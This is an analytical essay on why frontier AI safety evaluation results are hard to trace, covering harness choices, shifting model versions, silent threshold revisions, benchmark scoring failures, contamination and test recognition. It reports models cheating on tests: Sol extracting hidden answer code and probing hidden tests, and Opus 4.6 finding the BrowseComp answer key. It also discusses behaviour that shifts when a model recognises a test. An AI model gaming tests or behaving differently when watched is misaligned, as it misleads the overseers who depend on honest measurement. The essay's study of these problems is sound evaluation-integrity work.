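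Li and colleagues want every audit that serves as evidence for governance to publish a chronology of its own errors. Each entry would identify the error, when and how someone found it, which results it affected, and what a reader would have seen in the numbers. It would also state whether the error was there from the start or came in during a repair, how the auditors fixed it, how far the result moved, and what remains unfixed. They argue that nobody can audit an entry that omits the wrong number or the size of the change. Auditors may be reluctant to publish this, because the careful ones will have the longest lists and look the worst. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. If such a body required the chronology from everyone, a firm that reported no errors would have to explain why.

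## Whether there is one stable pipeline to trace

An auditor can trace the result of the invented hacking test because each step happened once. One checkpoint attempted 50 tasks in one harness, one program graded the runs, and one script turned the grades into 27.8%. Most tracing methods assume a similar process, in which a fixed model is run on a fixed test and produces one result. That can be accurate for a single number on a single day, but developers and testers change these components between reports, and sometimes between two numbers in the same report, while keeping the same name for the result.

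Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m on a benchmark as a chain of functions:

```
score(m) = A( E( I( m, P(D) ) ) )
```

D is the set of questions, and P turns them into prompts. I is the inference procedure that gets answers from the model. E extracts and scores those answers, and A combines the scores into one number. Each function works on the output of the one inside it, so a change anywhere can change the result. A reader who knows only the names of the model and the benchmark can't tell which functions produced the number. A safety claim also needs a threshold, and developers revise thresholds too.

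### The system behind a model's name

A safety report has a product name in its title, but testers often work on a slightly different version of the model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public chart of how long a task each model can handle, includes a result for an "early" Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can tell these versions apart by recording a digest of each file, but an outsider who tests a model over the internet can't do this because they don't have the file.

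*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that a hosted model's name doesn't determine what someone is testing. For each request, the provider combines model weights, hidden instructions, search tools, misuse filters, sampling settings, software and hardware, and it can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users found the new version excessively agreeable, and the company reversed the update within four days. The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

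According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the claim that a model has some property has two parts. The first is that someone tested a particular configuration and found the property, and the second is that people who use the model's name later will reach that same configuration. The second part can be false even when the first is true. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable over a given context, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if it always leads to the same configuration within that context. They call a claim "bound" if the name it relies on is stable wherever people intend to use the claim. A software audit usually meets this condition because it cites the digest of a program, whereas a test of a hosted model usually cites a name.

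To see whether providers' own labels could help, they looked at the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to responses. According to OpenAI's documentation, it identifies the configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names, using the same account, the same random seed and temperature zero each time, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which researchers commonly treat as fixed. The steadiest of these, GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints. The most common one appeared in 18.8% of responses, so two responses picked at random would have had the same fingerprint less than a fifth of the time. The April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 fingerprints.

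These are changes in metadata. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a request that reaches a different server with identical weights might get a new one. Ristea and Mavroudis report no change in behaviour alongside the fingerprint changes, so the dated models may have answered the same way for the whole two months. But an outsider couldn't have established that from the fingerprint, and OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

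### Two harnesses and two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

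The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had found something similar in July with the older Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

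Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage and said so. If OpenAI's tripling carried over to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% in a comparable harness. Astra would still be far ahead, but by less than the headline suggested. ARC Prize now explains on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that results use either harness, so readers have to check which one each score used.

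Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparisons because it treats every company's model alike. The adapter's score is closer to the best the model can do, which is more relevant for a dangerous ability because an attacker would choose the set-up that works. A safety report that gave only the equivalent of 62.7% would leave out more than a third of what the model could do.

### How to count a cheat

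METR's chart shows a 50% time horizon for each model. This is how long a human expert would need for a task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR calculated three different time horizons for Sol.

| Treatment of runs in which Sol cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
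| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness, though it believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate.

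In the invented hacking test, the result ranged only from 27.8% to 33.3%, depending on the treatment of ten exploits. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest because a time horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and the cheating affected some of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls. If METR discards the runs with cheating, it has no data for several of those tasks. If it counts them as successes, the curve extends far past the longest task in the suite, which takes a person less than 30 hours.

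METR decided that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. An auditor could verify every run behind the 11.3-hour figure, but METR did not base its conclusion on that figure.

### Corrections to the analysis and the tests

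In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the step that turns graded runs into a time horizon. The calculation, as METR (2026) explains in a post later that month, assumes that a model's chance of success on a task depends on the task's length:

```
p = σ( β × (log h − log t) )
```

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it gives 50% when t equals h. The software should choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March, it also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction didn't change any run or grade, so an auditor who compared every log entry with its transcript would not have found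 the error.

The post also tests other choices a reasonable analyst might make, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then about 12 hours. In one test, METR pretended the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better than its real performance, but its horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, so it reached further into the long tasks. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply. However, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

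Excluding tasks that are publicly available online reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes this mostly to a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well, and suspects that it shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The same change shifted most other models' horizons by 5 to 10%. METR found that reasonable choices generally produce estimates within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. A 20% correction is small by comparison, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose policy required stronger safeguards at 10 hours.

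Even METR's descriptions of its own procedure differ. Its chart page describes six attempts at each task, while the March post gives eight as typical, with some variation. The two pages may describe different periods. METR also notes that it often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

Tests change as well. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 had 50 problems at its launch and has 43 in the corrected version, so scores from before and after June come from different tests with the same name. METR's chart page makes this kind of change clearer by labeling the original series 1.0 and the series with more tasks 1.1.

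### Thresholds that change between reports

A company's policy can change after an evaluation is finished or while the next one is under way. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set capability thresholds and promise to test for them. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. For eight pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and Zhu asked whether a reader of that account would learn about each material change.

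For 118 of 392 material changes, or 30%, the account did not mention the change at all. For another 134, it mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. Under Zhu's strict definition, which counts both groups, 64% of changes were silent. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress. The next version replaced the dates and the factor of two with "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A tester could have compared a result with the old threshold, but the new one specifies neither the baseline nor the size of the acceleration.

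Zhu also found that, across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Where developers gave an account of their changes, 70% of these weakenings were silent under the strict definition, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu does not infer intent, since changelog writers may be keener to describe additions.

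The percentages depend on how finely a document is divided into commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%. No other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction. Two other models checked a sample and fairly often disagreed with the final codes about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The 30% is therefore more reliable than the 64%. The "silent" changes were still public, and anyone with both versions could compare them.

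Anyone tracing evaluation data needs to know which version of a document they have. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed a document's text, two of them materially, but kept its web address or version label. Only Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show every edit, but it didn't do so for the largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict definition.

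### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues looked systematically for such problems in eight public benchmarks of cybersecurity knowledge and analysis, which together contain 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models on the benchmarks and compared each benchmark's documented pipeline with the one in its released code. Where they could, they changed one setting at a time and measured the effect on the scores.

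They identified 15 kinds of failure and checked all eight benchmarks for each, which makes 120 checks. They found 34 failures. Every benchmark had at least two, and CTI-Bench had the most, with eight.

| Stage | Failure | Benchmarks affected | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nearly all questions test either recall or analysis | 5 | Over 95% of one kind |
| Questions | Errors in the answer key | 7 | 238 confirmed in 998 suspect questions |
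| Prompt | A placeholder in the instructions confuses the model | 1 | 90.9 points* |
| Prompt | The instructions conflict with the question | 1 | One letter given on 33% of questions that needed several |
| Prompt | The model's style of answer doesn't fit the template | 2 | 48 points* |
| Inference | A stop signal ends the answer too early | 2 | 85.9 points |
| Inference | The token budget is too small | 1 | 81 points |
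| Inference | The code uses different sampling settings from the paper | 1 | 40 points |
| Scoring | Two extraction rules read the same answer differently | 2 | 79.7 points |
| Scoring | Unreadable answers drop out of the denominator | 3 | 99.8 points |
| Scoring | Low scores are good on one test and bad on a similar one | 2 | 5 places in the ranking |
| Scoring | The style of prompt changes the score | 1 | 40 points |
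| Aggregation | Ranking the options by probability and reading a written answer give different scores | 2 | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Similar tasks have different rules for partial credit | 2 | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Scores with different denominators are treated as comparable | 2 | 90.5 points |

The two effects with an asterisk are estimates from a comparison with other models, so part of the gap could reflect the models themselves. The figure for the answer keys covers only questions on which most models disagreed with the key, so it doesn't mean that about a quarter of all answers in the keys are wrong.

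In some cases, a benchmark's settings or scoring rules produced a misleading score. One benchmark stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning that contains a line break, so it never reached an answer and scored 0%. When allowed to finish, it scored 85.9%. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any request for fewer than 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because a few error messages happened to contain the right letter. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On a third benchmark, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because the benchmark ignored unreadable answers, the model scored 100%.

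An evaluator who sees 0% or 100% will probably investigate, so the moderate errors may be more dangerous in practice. The table shows the worst cases, several of which affected only one model. Where the paper gives a median, it is often much smaller, such as 1.3 points for extraction rules and 7 points for prompt style. Still, the combined effect changed the order of the models. When the researchers reran everything in a harness with consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low.

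The average score also rose on all eight benchmarks in the consistent harness, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points. Most of the failures had therefore made the models look weaker than they were, and in a test of dangerous abilities such errors could make a model seem safer than it is. Part of the rise comes from the researchers' choice to use a language model to recognise correct answers in any format. They accept that others could defend stricter scoring, although a second model gave the same verdict as the first in 99.6% of cases.

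The researchers examined public question-and-answer tests, not the private tests or the agents that matter most in safety reports. A developer that runs its own test repeatedly should also notice a broken stop signal sooner than someone who downloads the test. But the audit shows how little the usual documentation establishes. Of the 72 settings the researchers listed, nine for each benchmark, the documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the released code on another eight, so only 28 were both specified and consistent.

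### 243 configurations under one label

Suppose the invented hacking test has five components: the checkpoint, the harness, the task set, the grader and the analysis script. Over a few months, the team produces three versions of each. If the versions can be combined freely, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible configurations, any of which could appear in a report as "the hacking test". If the threshold has also had three versions, there are 729 possible comparisons between a result and a threshold.

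No developer would run all 243 configurations, which would take 48,600 runs at 200 runs each. A developer could instead start from one configuration and change one component at a time, which takes only 11 configurations and 2,200 runs. This would show which single changes matter but miss effects that need two changes at once. Qwen3.6's score of 0% may be an example. Berriche and colleagues recovered the answers by removing the stop signal and also raising the token budget from 100 to 2,048 so that the model could finish reasoning. Either change alone might have left the score close to zero.

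A team probably uses a dozen of the 243 configurations and drops old versions as it goes. The process map is still correct for any one of them. Errors arise when an auditor maps this month's configuration and applies the findings to a number from last spring, or when a reader compares two numbers that share only a label. The team may also have tried several configurations before choosing which result to publish. A higher score may then come not from a better model but from a better harness or, as with Google DeepMind's recalculated score, from extra attempts.

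### How far version numbers help

The obvious reply is to give every component a version number. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, includes version-locked evaluation in its research agenda. For safety reports, this could mean reporting the exact version of every component with each result, and assigning a new number whenever a component changes. Combined with stored transcripts, this would deal with many of the cases above.

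| What changed or went wrong | With version numbers and stored transcripts | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the analysis | Anyone with the graded runs can recalculate | Nothing |
| Treatment of cheating | The tester can calculate the result under each rule | A reason to prefer one rule |
| Error in an answer key | The tester can regrade the old answers | Nothing, if the question itself was sound |
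| Different harness | Readers can see that two scores aren't comparable | New runs that would make them comparable |
| Faulty prompt, stop signal or token budget | Readers can see why the score was bad | The answers that the model never gave |
| Revised threshold | Anyone can compare the two texts | The developer's reasons |
| Undisclosed change to a hosted model | Testers can give the date and the name they used | The configuration that they tested |

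Berriche and colleagues draw the main distinction, which is whether fixing a fault requires running the model again. A tester can usually fix a fault in scoring or aggregation by rescoring the model's stored answers, but a fault in the prompt or in inference requires a new run. Eight of their 34 failures were in the prompt or inference stages. A few of the failures in later stages also need new runs, because a different style of prompt produces different answers.

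Running the model again may be impossible. Providers withdraw old models, and developers have little reason to keep every pre-release checkpoint once the final version is out. If someone later discovers that the token budget was faulty, the version number may identify a checkpoint that no longer exists. Comparing Sol with its successors in a new harness also requires access to Sol. Before dropping an old harness, a developer could run the old and new versions on one model and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra. It could also keep the weights of any checkpoint that a safety report cites for as long as it relies on the report.

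Even when the model is still available, nobody can repeat an agent's run exactly. The model may choose a different first step, a web page may have changed, or a tool may respond more slowly. New runs with the same version numbers can show whether the success rate is similar, but the original transcript is the only evidence of what happened in a particular attempt.

A version number is also reliable only if developers change it whenever the contents change. Ristea and Mavroudis illustrate this with Git, a system for tracking changes to code. A programmer can attach a tag such as "version 2" to one state of the code and later move it to another, but a commit hash always identifies the same state because Git computes it from the content. The dated model names and the nine replaced framework files are more like tags. Developers could solve the problem for files by using digests, but a hosted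 model is a service assembled anew for each request. Its provider would have to attest to the whole configuration, which it may be unwilling to do.

Outsiders can try to recognise a model without the provider's help by sending it a set of questions, storing the pattern of answers, and repeating the questions later. One such method needs only eight questions to distinguish between 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But it was designed to tell different models apart, and a small change within one model is harder to detect. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public questions, so that others can repeat the check, and some secret ones that change over time. If the answers to the secret questions shift while those to the public ones stay the same, the provider may have tuned the model to pass the check. Ristea and Mavroudis concede that a determined provider could still defeat the check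 if it identified the questions.

Version numbers don't settle which configuration should count, either. METR could attach complete version numbers to 11.3, 71 and 270 hours, and readers would still have to decide what a cheat means. A team can settle some of these questions in advance, but others will only come up later. Suppose that a year after the hacking test, someone finds that the token budget had cut off 15 of the 120 failed runs. If the team has kept every component, it could repeat those tasks with a larger budget and publish a corrected figure. If it has deleted the checkpoint, it can only give a range. With crashes excluded and exploits counted as failures, the success rate would be between 50 and 65 out of 180, or 27.8% to 36.1%, a range that includes the 30% threshold.

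## Whether evaluation data serves a single purpose

A version number identifies the test behind a result, but not how people used that test beforehand. Most tracing methods assume that a developer collects evaluation data for the safety report and uses it only there, in which case a result's history begins with the runs that produced it. But if engineers had already spent three months improving the model on the same 50 hacking tasks, the history begins with the first of those sessions, and most of it involves teams that have no part in writing the report.

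### What else developers do with a test

Steering training is probably the most common of the other uses. Engineers change something about the training, run a chosen set of benchmarks and keep the change if the scores rise, which they call hillclimbing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, treats this as normal practice. Companies keep some tests out of the process to get a fair final measure, but according to Lambert nobody discloses which ones. GSM8K and MATH, two popular mathematics benchmarks, come with training questions in the same style as the test. A model trained on those questions may score higher, but its score is then weaker evidence of general mathematical skill.

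A test can also become a training environment. To train an agent by trial and error, a developer needs tasks, a sandbox (a closed-off computer system for the agent to work in) and an automatic grader, and an agent evaluation already has all three. Lambert's economic explanation is that good training data is scarce, so a company that doesn't track a particular benchmark may sensibly train on it. There is less public evidence about safety tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses work in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert behaviour and then tested them for it. The training and the test had the same target, though not necessarily the same tasks.

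Engineers also use tests to tune monitors, the programs that watch an agent and block dangerous actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes one such monitor and the common pitfall of having the same people build a safeguard and its benchmark. Some of the monitor's rules block made-up web addresses such as evil.com. A monitor can get a good score by blocking addresses that no real attacker would use, so the developers left those rules out of the version for real use. They also wrote 630 new scenarios in categories their first benchmark had left out. This is a sensible check against overfitting, but it would help to have outsiders write scenarios too.

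Release decisions influence which results reach the public. Anthropic based its release decision for Claude Opus 4.6 partly on trends it observed during training, so results from unreleased checkpoints were part of the evidence. If a company retrains a model after a bad result and tests it again, the published score is the one that led the company to stop retraining.

Researchers use tests as experimental material. Anthropic's researchers used the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to look for internal signs that a model recognises a test. Marketing departments want high scores. Lambert mentions rumours that major companies use custom prompts for important benchmarks. The Opus 4.6 card contains a mild, fully disclosed example. A prompt telling the model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, and to write its own tests first, raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 80.84% to 81.4%.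 Anthropic reported both figures and put the lower one in its main table.

| Earlier use of the test | What may explain a later score | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering training | Engineers kept the changes that raised this score | Every run on the test during training, with the decision that followed |
| Training environment | The model has practised these tasks or similar ones | Origin of each training task |
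| Tuning a monitor | The monitor recognises these particular attacks | Date of each rule and the transcripts behind it |
| Release decision | The company stopped testing when the result was acceptable | All release candidates with their scores |
| Research | Tasks or answers have appeared in a publication | List of published tasks and transcripts, with dates |
| Marketing | The prompt suits this test unusually well | Every prompt that staff tried, with its score |

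An ordinary log covers one evaluation, so it contains none of these records. A developer would need a separate log for the test set, with an entry each time anyone uses it. Suppose the team behind the invented hacking test tunes its prompts on 35 of the 50 tasks and keeps the other 15 for the final result.

| Date (invented) | Team | Use | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Evaluation | Tuned the prompts | 1–35 |
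| 16 March | Training | Compared ten checkpoints and kept the best on tasks 36–50 | 1–50 |
| 30 March | Monitoring | Wrote rules from the transcripts | 1–20 |
| 13 April | Evaluation | Reported the winning checkpoint's score | 36–50 |

The evaluation team can truthfully write that it never tuned its prompts on tasks 36 to 50, but the training team had already used those tasks to pick the checkpoint. Suppose the ten checkpoints are equally good and each would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run. A checkpoint chosen in advance would solve 6 of the 15 on average. If the checkpoints' results are independent, the best of the ten would solve about 9 on average, or 60%, just by luck. An inflated score overstates the danger on a test of dangerous abilities, which is the cautious error, but it makes the model look safer than it is on a test of how often it refuses harmful requests.

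The evaluation team's own records would not show what happened on 16 March, and neither would a process map that starts with the team's test plan. PROV can already express each line of the usage log as a `used` statement, which links an activity to the task set.

### What benchmark developers expected

Developers of public safety benchmarks often don't know what happens to their benchmarks afterwards. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five such developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*, for about an hour each, from November 2025 to January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their subjects included mental health, bias, toxicity and human well-being.

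The participants intended their benchmarks for hillclimbing, measuring progress and comparing models across the industry. One also hoped that safety benchmarks could be used to hold companies to account "in a way that is not influenced by their own model development". These aims conflict if they apply to the same questions, because once a company has hillclimbed on a benchmark, its own model development has influenced the score.

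The participants got no feedback on whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended. One had put his on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. When the industry participants evaluated products themselves, they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating took time and nobody rewarded it.

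The five people interviewed can't represent a field, and the researchers found them mainly through their own contacts and social media. None of the listed subjects is a weapon or hacking test of the kind that determines a capability threshold. The study is better evidence that the gap between intended and actual use exists than of how common it is. One result is more persuasive because the researchers weren't looking for it. They had tried to limit the interviews to how the meaning of a concept such as "harm" changes over time, but participants kept bringing up leaked questions, tests that every model passes, and Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it).

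*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) adds a problem it calls circularity. Goodhart's law assumes that the goal stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it, but in circularity the test changes what people take the goal to be. If a company trains for years against one set of harmful requests, its staff may come to think of "safe" as "refuses these requests". A complete usage log would show that the company had used the same set for years, but only the way its reports define "safe" would show the change in meaning.

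### Contamination, canary strings and held-out sets

Contamination can happen without intent to cheat. Developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public, and people paste test questions into chatbots. Lambert reports that WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, overlapped with safety evaluations. Anthropic trains on conversations from users who opt in, so test questions could reach its models the same way. The company filters its data and tests for contamination, but it admits in the Opus 4.6 card that removing test material is "not an exact science".

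The usual way to check training data for test questions is to look for matching text. The Tülu 3 paper, which describes an open model, reports searching for any sequence of eight words or word fragments that a training prompt shared with a test prompt, and finding overlaps in several popular datasets. This method reliably catches copies, but it also flags harmless phrases like "Which of the following is the best example" and misses a question that someone has translated, reworded or given new numbers.

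Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can slightly alter the test questions and see whether the score drops. Lambert warns that a drop doesn't confirm contamination, because the model may have been trained for one question format. In experiments on the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, rewarding answers at random during training still raised benchmark scores. That should happen only if the model had already been trained on very similar material, but it doesn't show which questions that material included.

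A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. An outsider can give the model the first half and see whether it supplies the rest. If the missing half has 16 characters with 16 possible values each, a guess has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being right, so a correct answer shows that the model has seen the string. It doesn't show that the model has seen the test, since people also quote canary strings in papers and online discussions. A wrong answer doesn't rule out that the model has seen the test, since someone may have copied the questions without the string, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it.

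A held-out set, which nobody uses until the final measurement, can show whether an improvement carries over to new tasks. Text matching and canary strings cannot show this. But small held-out sets give imprecise estimates. Suppose a model solves 21 of the 35 hacking tasks that the team worked with (60%) and 6 of the 15 that the team held out (40%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With ten times as many tasks and the same percentages, it would run from about 11 to 29 points. Even a real gap could mean that the held-out tasks were harder, unless the team assigned tasks to the two groups at random.

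Held-out tasks also become less useful as they are used. One benchmark developer told Li, Tang and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until you share it with someone, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. An outsider who tests a model over the internet has to send the tasks to the model's developer, so they stay private only if that developer doesn't train on them.

None of these methods covers answers that an agent finds during the test itself. The appendix to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The blocklist presumably names sites the model wasn't allowed to open. Such a list can include only leaks the evaluators already know about.

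### Claude on both sides of the test

Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, and warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic gives two reasons for believing this wasn't a significant risk. Models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular because the search for evidence relied on infrastructure that the model had helped repair. But outside testers also examined the model, and Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job.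 Anthropic could count their answers without relying on Claude's code, although employees have their own biases.

An unintentional bug is a more likely problem than sabotage. If Claude misunderstands a task, it may introduce the same misunderstanding when it repairs the grader, and then receive full marks. The history of the evaluation code is worth requesting, along with a record of which changes a model wrote and who reviewed them.

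Claude has also evaluated later models. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary page on the model, Opus 4.6 was one of several judges that scored mathematical proofs for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, and it served as a grader and transcript reviewer. Having an older model judge a newer one avoids literal self-grading, but both come from the same company and may share blind spots.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic used Claude in September 2026 to measure how much of the company's research Claude does. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents dated July, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 items, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how people did each task and how much AI was involved, and a separate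 Claude rated the result on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI does most of the work from a general instruction and a human supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5.

Using a separate Claude as the rater prevents the researching model from marking its own report, but it doesn't help if both overestimate what Claude does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but tended to favour long answers and their own. If Claude's ratings matched people's for 80% of the work, and every error placed work at AL4 that belonged at a lower level, the true share would be 6% instead of 26%. That would still be a sharp rise from February, so the rise is more certain than the exact share. A task list from July may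 also include work that the company took on only because Claude could do it.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also plans to bring in independent evaluators, whose work would include monitoring key metrics. They would help this index most by rating a random sample of the 378 detailed items without seeing Claude's ratings.

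A judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model improved itself under the supervision of a model judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. If both figures cover the same answers, the judge was accepting at least 74 wrong answers in every 100 by the end. Judges from other model families and a panel of three judges applying a strict rule accepted many of the same errors. The hidden answer key revealed these errors because neither the model nor the judge could influence it.

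### When a model recognises the test

A model can spoil a test without having trained on it or written any of its code. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, while taking the online search test BrowseComp, noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed that they came from a benchmark, identified it as BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. The model got around the test with the same skill the test was supposed to measure. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such agents with ordinary software, which doesn't normally redesign its strategy mid-test to get a better score.

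Such cases are easy to spot when the model writes down its suspicions, as it did in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has also used a natural language autoencoder, a method for reading a model's internal state, to find recognition that the model doesn't mention. Signs of this appeared on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that unspoken recognition is considerably more common than spoken recognition. That is plausible, but the 9% comes from a different evaluation, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

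Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't necessarily. In the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and rarer when they introduced such reasoning. Some of that model's good behaviour in the test therefore depended on its reasoning about being tested.

This weakens inferences from tests to deployment more for good behaviour than for dangerous capabilities. A model that builds working malware in a test it recognises can build malware, but one that behaves well in such a test may have done so because of the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise well-designed evaluations.

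Reusing test data in training may make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that a benchmark similar to a model's training material measures both the ability to do the task and the ability to detect the test, and that nobody can separate the two using the benchmark alone. It concludes that every safety evaluation is suspect in principle. That conclusion is too broad, because a finding of danger holds even if the model recognized the test, but it is a good reason to ask what a model was trained on before accepting a finding of safety.

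### TRACE

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit for this problem, called the Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, or TRACE. It starts from a quantity they call the Evaluation Differential:

```
ED = P_T − P_D
```

P_T is how often a model shows a behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it does so under conditions that resemble ordinary use. For behaviours measured by a score instead of a rate, P_T and P_D are average scores. A model has a separate ED for each behaviour. To compare behaviours, an auditor can divide each ED by the standard deviation of the scores.

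Evaluators can't calculate the ED from an average over test-like and ordinary conditions. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test-like case and in no ordinary case, while another behaves safely in half the cases of each kind. If half the runs come from each condition, both models score 50%, but the ED is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. More runs won't help unless the evaluators record the condition for each run.

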